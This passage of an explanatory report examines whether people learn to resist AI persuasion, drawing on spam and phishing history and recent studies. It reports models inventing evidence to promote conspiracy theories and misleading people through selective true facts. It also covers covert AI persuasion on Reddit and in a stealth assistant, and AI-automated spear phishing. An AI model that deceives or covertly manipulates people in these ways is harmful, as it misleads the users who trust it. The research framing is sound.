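The Google results also suggest that learned resistance levels off before the effect reaches zero, so it is risky to extend a trend from two early measurements. In an invented example, a model's persuasive effect starts at 10 points and falls toward 6, with the remaining gap halving every six months. A tester would measure 10 points at the start and 8 after six months. If she drew a straight line through those points, she would expect the effect to disappear two and a half years after the start. It would actually be about 6.1 points by then and would hardly fall further.

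## What happened to spam and phishing as people and filters learned?

Email spam met growing resistance, as advertising did, but much of that resistance came from filters that removed messages before anyone read them. Senders then rewrote their messages to get past the filters. Because the response to spam depends on filters, senders and readers, it is hard to tell how much readers have learned.

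### Filters that count words

In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) described a filter that learned from each user's mail. Before that, he had spent six months writing rules by hand. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of his other mail. But the last few percent of spam were hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate messages.

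His new program counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. It used these counts to calculate, for each word, the probability that a message containing it was spam. For each new message, it combined the probabilities of the fifteen most telling words and filtered out the message if the result was above 0.9.

In Graham's mail, "sex" had a probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. If the two words are independent clues, and spam and legitimate mail are equally likely to begin with, the probability that a message with both is spam is

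(0.97 × 0.99) / (0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01) = 0.9997.

Words that are rare in spam count in the message's favor. Suppose the same message also contains three words with a probability of 0.05 each (an invented figure). The result is then

(0.97 × 0.99 × 0.05³) / (0.97 × 0.99 × 0.05³ + 0.03 × 0.01 × 0.95³) = 0.32,

and the message gets through. This keeps the filter from deleting a doctor's email that happens to mention sex, but it also gives spammers a way in.

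Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and flagged no legitimate ones. He knew spammers would adapt, and he compared earlier methods to pesticides that breed resistant insects. But he expected his filter to keep up, because it updated its probabilities as new mail came in. If spammers misspelled a suspicious word, for example, the misspelling would soon be even stronger evidence of spam. He thought that with good enough filters, spam would become unprofitable and spammers would give up.

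Spammers soon learned to fool this kind of filter by adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. By 2008, they were sending more than 120 billion messages a day, according to one industry estimate.

### A game between filter and sender

Concept drift is a change over time in what the clues mean, which causes a model trained on old examples to make more mistakes on new ones. It can happen without anyone trying to evade the filter, as when someone buys a house and "mortgage" becomes a weaker sign of spam in her mail. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out that spam is a harder problem because spammers change their messages in response to the filter.

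One model treats spam filtering as a game between the sender and the filter. The sender gains from each spam message that gets through, but each change made to evade the filter can weaken the sales pitch. The sender's best strategy is to find the changes that get the message past the filter with the least loss of value, and to make them only if that loss is smaller than the gain from getting through. A filter can take this strategy into account. When a message looks innocent, the filter works out which spam messages a sender could have turned into it, and how likely those are.

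Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary word filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When a simulated sender could add up to 20 words to each one, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while a filter designed to anticipate the sender's changes missed 93. When the sender replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the specially designed filter missed 164. The specially designed filter had an unrealistic advantage because it had exact information about the sender's costs and strategy.

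Changes in email that were not attempts to evade the filters did much less harm. When the researchers trained the filters on one collection of email and tested them on another, the results were only slightly worse than with matching collections. The ordinary filter could therefore handle unfamiliar mail, even though it failed completely against a sender who adapted to it. Retesting it on the original 481 messages would still have produced 94 misses, however much spam was getting through in practice.

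A frozen persuader has the same limitation. If its score falls, people have become more resistant to that model, but they may be less resistant to a current model that avoids the features they have learned to distrust.

The game between the sender and the filter did not reach a stable state when the researchers ran it for many rounds. The sender added innocent-looking words, then dropped them when the filter began to treat them as suspicious. After that, the words looked innocent again, so the sender went back to them. The clues people use to spot AI text could come and go in the same way.

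### Why spam paid when almost nobody bought

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how often spam led to a sale. They infiltrated the Storm botnet, a network of infected computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to point to harmless copies of the advertised websites. One campaign sold drugs from an online pharmacy, mostly for "male enhancement".

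| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages addressed | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 |
| Attempts to buy something | 28 |

There was one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages. The 28 attempted purchases would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. But the researchers had intercepted only about 1.5% of the botnet's activity, so they estimated that the whole campaign earned about $7,000 a day. If it had run all year at its usual rate, it would have made about $3.5 million. They warn that this extrapolates from very few sales in a single campaign.

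The campaign could make money only if sending was very cheap. Spam services reportedly charged a little under $80 per million messages, so the 350 million messages would have cost over $25,000 to send, roughly ten times the campaign's revenue. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves, using other people's computers. Their main cost would then have been the wages of a few programmers, and sending another million messages would have cost almost nothing.

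The tiny response rate does not show that people had learned to ignore spam, because the researchers could not tell how many messages reached an inbox. If one in ten did, about 0.03% of the people who could have seen the message visited the website. If only one in a thousand did, the figure would be 3%, higher than the 2.15% response rate the researchers cite for advertising by post. The same 10,522 visits could therefore have come from a very resistant audience or quite a receptive one.

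Filters stopped a great deal of spam. In the researchers' test accounts, about 7 in 100,000 pharmacy messages reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox. Many mail providers also used blocklists, which record the internet addresses of computers known to send spam. Of the infected computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one such list. Most of these were already listed when the researchers first saw them receive instructions to send spam, and half of the rest were added within about an hour and a half. However, many smaller providers seemed to have no effective protection.

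### A letter that most people laugh at

Some senders may want few replies. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, examined emails that promise a share of a fortune to anyone who helps to move it. In one online collection of these scams, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named other West African countries. Many people associate Nigeria with this scam, so naming it seems a poor way to fool as many people as possible.

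Herley argues that the emails cost almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a long correspondence. The scammer wastes that work if the person becomes suspicious before paying. An absurd letter puts off people who would have backed out later, so most of those who answer are unusually gullible.

The table uses invented figures for letters sent to 10 million people. Each reply costs the scammer $20 in labor, and each victim pays $2,000.

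| Letter | Replies | Victims | Payments | Labor | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 10,000 | 80 | $160,000 | $200,000 | −$40,000 |
| Absurd | 500 | 50 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |

The absurd letter gets 95% fewer replies but more than half as many victims. Someone who counted only replies would conclude that the public had almost stopped falling for the scam.

An average persuasion score can hide vulnerable people in the same way. A model that moves everyone by 1 point gets the same score as one that moves 2% of people by 50 points and the rest not at all.

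Herley's argument is a theoretical model. He did not test whether absurd letters attract more credulous people, and scammers may just copy letters that have worked before. In the model, if a chatbot could handle each correspondence for 20 cents, the plausible letter in the example would make $158,000 and the absurd one $99,900. The scammer would switch to the plausible letter, and 30 more cautious people would lose their money. If the model is right, scams should become more believable as conversation gets cheaper.

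### Did people learn as well?

Blocklists and filters require no effort from the reader. Neither does sender authentication, which lets a mail server check whether a message came from the domain in its address, though a scam can still pass the check. Employers have also tried to teach staff to recognize phishing emails, which trick people into revealing a password or opening a harmful link.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. For eight months in 2023, the organization sent its staff one fake phishing email a month. Employees who clicked the link saw a training page, except for a randomly chosen control group, who saw only an error message.

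Training reduced the share of people who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The content of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a link about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. After the first month, 9.7% of employees had clicked on at least one link, and by the end of the study 56% had. Employees who had recently taken the organization's required annual security course were no less likely to click.

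The effect was small partly because people paid little attention to the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on later emails than those who left one unfinished. They may have been more careful to begin with, but those who completed a page of plain advice showed no such advantage, which suggests that the interactive lessons helped.

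Other trials have been no more encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe one that followed 14,000 corporate employees for 15 months and found no benefit from training and some sign of harm. A smaller trial by the same team found a modest benefit, but emails worked just as well when they only warned of consequences for clicking again. People may gain more from being reminded that phishing exists than from the lesson. Proofpoint, which supplied the training platform for the San Diego trial, replied that research on learning could have predicted the results, so better-designed training might do more.

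The trial measured what the training added, so it cannot show how much employees had already learned from years of real phishing. The low click rate for the password email may mean that people have learned to distrust that kind of message but not links in general. It may also mean that they care more about vacation time than about passwords.

An accident during the trial allows a rough comparison between training and filters. The organization had to set its email system to let the fake phishing through. In two of the months, someone got the settings wrong for part of the control group, and the system quarantined nearly all the fake phishing sent to those people. Fake phishing may be easier for software to catch than real phishing, but the filter was still far more effective than the training.

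The large differences between emails also make learning over time hard to measure. Some earlier studies found that employees clicked less and less as training went on, but these studies had no untrained control group, and the later emails may have been less tempting. If the San Diego employees had received the vacation email first and the password email last, their click rate would have dropped by 29 points even if they had learned nothing.

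### Phishing written by AI

AI can now write phishing emails that work about as well as those by human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 volunteers into four groups to compare human experts with an AI tool that researched its targets online and wrote them personal emails. The click rate was 54% for fully automated emails, 54% for emails by human experts and 56% for AI emails with some human help, compared with 12% in the control group. With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a 20-point difference between AI and the experts. The models are also old, since an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, appeared in December 2024.

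Larger studies have had similar results. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 9,000 people at a university, in which AI-written emails that looked like internal messages were as effective as those written by communications professionals. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues started with only email addresses, searched for public information about the people who owned them, and sent phishing emails to 7,700 people. Personalized messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each, according to the security company Phishing Tackle.

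Three cents per message is far less than a human writer costs, but it comes to $30,000 per million messages, nearly 400 times the price of spam in 2008. At that price, personalized phishing would lose money if it made only one sale per 12 million messages. It is profitable only if many more people respond or each victim brings in much more money.

Personal details used to be a fairly good sign that an email was genuine, because few scammers would research an ordinary employee. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers to judge phishing emails that GPT-4o had written with four levels of detail about their jobs. With each extra level, the odds that people said they would click rose by 28%. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing, so they might act differently at work.

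Employers on Freelancer.com began to discount tailored cover letters within months of AI making them easy to write. Email users may eventually discount personal details too, but they have less reason to, because most emails that mention their colleagues and projects do come from someone at work.

People who can recognize older phishing emails may do worse on newer ones. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written phishing emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry collection. Their moderate knowledge of phishing was not enough to make the AI-written emails look suspicious. A quiz built from the older emails would have overstated how safe the participants were.

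None of these studies tested the same emails on new people over several years, so they cannot show whether resistance to AI phishing is growing. BIFOLD (2026), the Berlin institute where some of Czybik's team work, recommends that training cover personalized attacks, but also advises organizations to assume that some accounts will be compromised anyway and to limit the damage in advance.

### Why chatbots are harder to filter

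A spam filter works because email passes through the mail provider before it reaches the reader. Providers can still filter AI-written emails, and social media companies could filter posts in a similar way. But people open a chatbot because they want its answer, and the company that runs it is often the only one that can filter what it says. If that company is paid to promote a product, it has little reason to block the promotion.

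Deciding what a filter should remove is also harder for persuasive AI text than for spam. Email users mostly agree about which messages are spam, and Graham proposed a delete-as-spam button so they could train the filter. An argument for higher fuel taxes is not spam, even when a chatbot makes it very persuasively, and many people would object to software that hid it.

The formula from the first section gives a message's effect on people who receive it as *c*(1 − *rd*). If only a share *e* of the intended audience ever sees the message, the average effect on the whole audience is

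*e* × *c*(1 − *rd*).

Filters reduce *e*, while training is supposed to raise *r* or *d*. Tests that pay people to read the message set *e* to 1, so the model's score would stay the same even if a filter stopped 99 of every 100 AI-written campaign emails.

With chatbots, *e* depends mostly on how many people choose to use them, so a chatbot's benchmark score and its influence could move in opposite directions. Suppose a chatbot's effect falls from 10 points to 6 as people become warier, while the share of voters who discuss politics with it rises from 5% to 20% (all invented figures). Its benchmark score would fall 40%, but its average effect across all voters would more than double, from 0.5 points to 1.2.

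## Can AI persuaders adapt as fast as audiences learn?

Spammers got past filters by rewriting their messages, and AI developers can likewise change how their models write. Whether learned resistance would survive such changes depends on what makes AI persuasive. If AI persuades through its style, people lose nothing by learning to discount that style, but they may have to learn again when it changes. If it persuades by giving relevant information, someone who ignores everything a chatbot says about fuel taxes, for example, also misses the parts that are true and useful.

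### What makes a model more persuasive

In their British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether models' persuasiveness was affected by their size, their post-training, their instructions, and the amount of information they had about each participant. Post-training is the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a huge collection of text. The average version moved people by 9.4 points.

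| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Post-training for persuasion, openly available models | 2.3 |
| Post-training for persuasion, leading companies' models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

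A single OpenAI update raised persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Knowing people's opinions, age and politics helped very little, and no form of personalization added more than 1 point.

The researchers trace most of these gains to information density, the number of checkable factual claims a model makes in a conversation. Changes that made a model more persuasive usually also led it to make more claims, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among models that companies had post-trained themselves. Techniques from psychology, such as appealing to people's moral values, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

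These are correlations, and a model that uses more facts may differ in other ways too. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested the role of information more directly by removing one ingredient at a time. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a model that argued against it. Their belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version, but by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

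None of the researchers' other changes made a detectable difference. Belief fell by 13.8 points when the model's replies were half as long, by 11.9 when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, and by 9.1 when they warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds. The warning could still have halved the effect, as disclosing a chatbot's intent and instructions did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. People may also have resented learning that the campaign's chatbot had been told to hide its aim, and the warning revealed no such instruction.

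### AI against champion debaters

Information might also explain why AI now persuades better than experts. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran 18,978 text conversations in which 6,923 people talked to an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The experts were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

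| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Afterward they made 54% more factual claims, but their effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points.

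The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly their speed and reply length. The difference was then 0.0 points (95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Without the limits, the AI began replying almost instantly and wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters took about a minute and a half and wrote 54 words. With the limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

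The experiment changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. In *Just the Facts*, halving the length of the replies did not make them less persuasive, but the shorter replies still averaged nearly 200 words. Perhaps a model can use fewer words and stay as persuasive, as long as it has room for the evidence that matters most to the listener.

A confident tone seemed to help Claude in the quiz study, but it does not explain the AI's lead here. The AI used fewer words expressing complete certainty than its human rivals, and adjusting for these words did not shrink its lead.

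The AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against eighteen canvassers from a British firm that had collected over £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Information may matter less when the goal is action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI increased petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that providing information drove this effect. A model's effect on attitudes also didn't predict its effect on actions. If people learned to discount a chatbot's facts, its score on an attitude test could fall while it collected as many signatures as before.

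### Are people persuaded by facts or by the look of facts?

A long list of facts could persuade people because each fact adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include the one fact a particular person cares about, or because people take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. These explanations have very different consequences for benchmark decay, but Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell them apart.

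If people are persuaded by the number of facts in an AI's argument, they could learn to ignore it for the same reason that employers learned to discount tailored cover letters. Producing thirty relevant facts about rail fares used to require studying the subject. A chatbot can now do it for either side in seconds, so the number of facts is no longer much evidence of which side is right. If people are persuaded by the facts themselves, resisting would require checking those facts or finding the best ones on the other side, which takes far more work.

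Some evidence suggests that persuasion depends partly on how factual a message looks. In the contest with experts, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones. People were barely more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

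In the British experiments, greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Fact-checks rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive conditions would move people by 15.9 points. Conversations in those conditions averaged 22.5 claims, about seven of them inaccurate (30%), compared with 5.6 claims and about one inaccurate (16%) in the average condition.

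The false claims seem to be a byproduct of this persuasiveness, not its cause. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared persuasion toward and away from mostly false beliefs by asking 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then having a model argue for or against it. In three of the four experiments, the model was allowed to invent evidence. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. The standard version did about equally well.

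In the other experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for one. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not really argue for it, and often ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts. In the rest, it still raised belief somewhat by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context, so a careful reader could check every claim, find them all true and still be misled.

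In the last experiment, the researchers tested four newer models with their developers' normal safeguards in place and allowed them to invent evidence. The table covers the conversations in which the researchers told the model to promote the theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
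| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2's score is negative because it usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. Among the other three models, the one that made the fewest false claims raised belief the most, which again suggests that a model can mislead people without making many false claims.

### Will people stop trusting AI that misleads them?

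The psychologist Tom Stafford is optimistic. In *Language models are persuasive*, he argues that people in these experiments give the models the benefit of the doubt, and that the models would lose their influence if they lost that trust. He argues that people will eventually catch models that sacrifice accuracy for persuasion. Books can also be full of lies, and societies have learned to live with them through discussion, journalism and fact-checking. In a comment quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, he adds that if persuasion requires evidence, what can reasonably be claimed about reality will limit what people can be persuaded of.

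This argument depends on people noticing when a model is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people often don't. In one experiment, students discussed four reasoning questions with an AI that was always right or always wrong. On a fifth question, where the student was confident of the correct answer, the AI argued for the wrong one.

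| | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each question | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Students never saw the correct answers | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

Students who saw the answers learned to distrust the unreliable AI after four conversations. Those who did not see the answers may have learned nothing, since the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance.

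In an earlier experiment, even students who realized that an AI was often wrong could not tell why. They thought it was about equally likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them, although the researchers had told it to mislead them. Someone who attributes false claims to honest mistakes may trust the next model because it is more capable, without asking what its operator wants.

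People who ask a chatbot about tax policy or immigration rarely see the correct answer afterwards. Being misled may even make them trust AI more. In the first conspiracy experiment, participants' trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the model argued for a conspiracy theory and by 0.37 when it argued against one. Participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so a model that agreed with them may have seemed friendlier.

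Loyalty could also protect a misleading source. People who divide the media into good and bad sides may excuse a chatbot's mistakes as long as it seems to be on their side. If so, a chatbot could lose the trust of its opponents and still persuade the people most likely to use it.

There is also some encouraging evidence that people respond to corrections, at least when these come straight away. In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues told participants whom one model had misled that its claims might be false, then had a second model correct them. In the first experiment, this left belief 5.8 points lower than before the study. A journalist who exposed a dishonest campaign chatbot could do something similar for millions of people at once.

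Frequent users of AI were also harder to persuade in these experiments, which measured how much more people believed a theory after hearing the case for it than after hearing the case against it. This gap was 4.2 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in frequency of AI use, and 5.4 points larger for each standard deviation increase in trust in AI. Experience may have taught frequent users to be careful, though the studies of the tutorial and the flood barrier found no such link, and frequent users differ from other people in many ways.

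### How quickly can developers respond?

Developers often get better feedback than their audiences do. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AdLlama, an ad-writing model that Meta trained using feedback on how ads performed. If people grew tired of a phrase and stopped clicking, another round of training could lead a model like this to stop using it, even if nobody at the company had noticed the problem. Readers get no comparable feedback on which ads misled them.

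Political persuaders can track clicks and donations, but they cannot easily tell whether someone has changed their mind. The post-training in the British experiments relied on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants who had rated their opinions. Keeping up with a changing audience would require collecting data like this repeatedly. A government or a large company could afford to do so, and may not need the largest models, since the same training made a small, openly available model at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o.

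Models may also become more persuasive without anyone training them for it. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot made about 2.0 factual claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the earlier British experiments. They used the same persuasion instructions and some of the same issues, so the newer model is the most likely explanation, although they did not compare the two models directly.

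Developers cannot keep adding claims indefinitely. In the contest with experts, the persuasive effect rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 12 to 37 added about 4 points. If the pattern continued, another 4 points would take a total of more than 110 claims in one conversation, and few people would read them all. There may also be a limit to how far anyone will shift on an issue in one sitting, however good the arguments.

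Developers can also choose to make their models less persuasive. OpenAI's training evidently made GPT-5.2 refuse to promote conspiracy theories. In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg says AI companies and regulators could limit models to human speed and message length.

### A race between two rates

A simple model shows how these changes combine. In the formula from the first section, *c*(1 − *rd*), *c* is the effect on an unguarded person and 1 − *rd* is the share of it that survives resistance. Suppose that each year *c* grows by a fraction *g* as models improve, and the surviving share shrinks by a fraction *l* as audiences learn. Then

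effect next year = effect this year × (1 + *g*)(1 − *l*).

The persuasive effect stays the same when the audience's learning rate, *l*, equals *g*/(1 + *g*), where *g* is the AI persuader's rate of improvement. The effect falls if the audience learns faster than that and rises if the audience learns more slowly. The table uses invented rates and an initial effect of 10 points.

| Yearly growth in *c* | Yearly loss to resistance | After one year | After three years |
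|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| 25% | 20% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 40% | 10% | 12.6 | 20.0 |

In the middle row, the score never changes, although the model's effect on an unguarded person nearly doubles in three years.

OpenAI released the two versions of GPT-4o about seven months apart, and the newer one moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the older one. To cancel that gain, resistance would have had to remove about 27% of the newer version's effect in the same seven months. No study has found the general public becoming that much more resistant to AI so quickly. But a single update doesn't establish a trend, and two other models from early 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, were less persuasive than the updated GPT-4o even though they were probably much larger.

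The rates at which audiences learn and AI persuaders adapt are both unlikely to stay constant for long. Learned resistance to Google's advertisements leveled off, and models may be limited by how much people can read or change their minds. The outcome also depends on what people learn to distrust, because a new model can avoid a style that people distrusted in older ones.

In another invented example, a model has a *c* of 12 and a discount *d* of 0.5. At first, 20% of people recognize its style, and every six months half of those who don't yet recognize it learn to. Its effect starts at 10.8 points and drops to 8.4 after six months, 7.2 after a year and 6.3 after two years. If the developer releases a model with a new style every six months, and recognition goes back to 20% each time, the newest model's effect will never drop below 8.4 points, even though people keep learning.

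If people learn to suspect the chatbot's purpose instead of its style, a new style would no longer help, because people who believe that a campaign's chatbot serves the campaign will believe the same of the next version. After two years, the developer would have to raise *c* by about 71%, from 12 to 20.6, to get back to 10.8 points. In the British experiments, the most persuasive combination beat the average condition by slightly less than that, 69%.

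## How could learned resistance be measured?

None of the experiments described so far tested the same AI persuader on comparable people in different years, so nobody knows how fast audiences are learning to resist. Even a clear fall in a model's score would not prove that resistance had grown, because the score could also fall if people seldom engaged with the model, had taken too many similar surveys, or had become familiar with the topics. It could also fall if some participants let a chatbot answer for them or if the model refused to argue.

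### When people rarely hear the argument

In a field experiment, a chatbot had little effect on the political views of people who used it for their own purposes. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant resembling commercial ones and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

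For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had a secret instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the assistant without that instruction. At the end, one of those two groups had one conversation with a chatbot that argued directly against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

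| What people experienced | Shift toward the chatbot's side | Equivalent change in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of occasional hidden arguments | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

People who had the open conversation moved about ten times as far as those given the hidden arguments, though both groups had used the assistant for equally long. The small effect of the hidden arguments is therefore not evidence that people had learned to resist AI.

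One reason for the difference is that people rarely saw the hidden arguments. The assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw it mentioned. Exposure would have been even lower without the economics story and suggested conversation topics that the researchers added to everyone's home page after five weeks.

But low exposure explains only part of the gap. The secret instruction raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people it reached, still only a fifth of 0.36. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open conversation. Many people had read them weeks before the final survey.

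Resistance may also have played some part. People in the stealth group were slightly more likely to say the assistant was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it. But Velez and colleagues did not give this group the open conversation at the end, so the experiment cannot show whether eight weeks of hidden arguments had made people harder to persuade.

Another result from the same project could be mistaken for learned resistance. Before the field experiment, the researchers tested open conversations about basic income on 1,000 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. One model moved them by 0.56 standard deviations and another by 0.82. The voters, who had spent three months with a chatbot, moved by 0.36. Those three months may have made them warier, but they also came from a different population, and people who regularly take paid surveys may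 be easier to move.

### Getting anyone to listen

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. To test how hard it is to get people to receive a chatbot's message, the researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms that offered $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ads, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages.

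The researchers estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. This comparison depends heavily on how much of each method's effect remains outside an experiment. The researchers assumed that chatbots would keep their whole effect and that advertisements would keep 1% of theirs, the lowest guess from the twelve experts they consulted. The median guess was 14%, which would cut the cost of advertisements to about $7 per voter, far less than the chatbot's.

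The Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasiveness is the "easy" part and winning someone's attention is harder. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar argument using evidence from the American midterm elections. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters its chatbot texted replied. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans, who paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising, did worse than the polls had predicted.

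The election result is weak evidence about AI persuasion, since many other things influence voters and a generated video is not a conversation. The reply rate is more useful, but it has two possible explanations. People may ignore all political texts, as they presumably did before chatbots. Or they may have learned that such texts now come from machines, which would be real resistance, like learning to skip web banners. A campaign could test which explanation is right by randomly assigning voters to receive texts from volunteers or from a chatbot, and repeating the comparison in later elections.

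Experiments do not always overstate how persuasive AI is outside the lab. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a covert study in which Zurich researchers had GPT-4o reply to real posts on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum OpenAI used for its persuasion test. The AI accounts changed people's minds often enough to rank around the 98th percentile of users, whereas OpenAI's graders had put the same model's arguments at about the 78th. People who post there have asked for counterarguments, so the AI did not have to win their attention.

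Testers pay participants in persuasion benchmarks to attend to the chatbot, so they would need a separate experiment, in which participants are free to ignore it, to measure whether people have become more likely to do so.

### When the participants or the test have changed

Taking part in an experiment can weaken people's response when they take it again. In *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015) had people complete 12 experimental tasks twice, a few days, a week or a month apart. The average effect fell from 0.82 to 0.63 standard deviations, almost a quarter, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*. The drop was largest among people whom the researchers had switched to a different version of the experiment, but the researchers had no direct evidence of why.

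AI persuasion studies could easily run out of participants who are new to them. Chen and colleagues estimate that Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, and their own two experiments needed more than 10,000 participants. People who have already argued with several research chatbots may guess the purpose of the next one. If the benchmark's score falls for that reason, the general public may still be as easy to persuade as before.

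A yearly benchmark would probably lose less than a quarter this way, because Chandler and colleagues repeated identical tasks within about a month. *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, which examines Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, notes that researchers have rarely shown that past participation changes how people there behave. The simplest check is to run the test on people who are new to such studies. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* used this check when it failed to reproduce a well-known effect on Mechanical Turk. The effect should have reappeared among newcomers if experience had weakened it.

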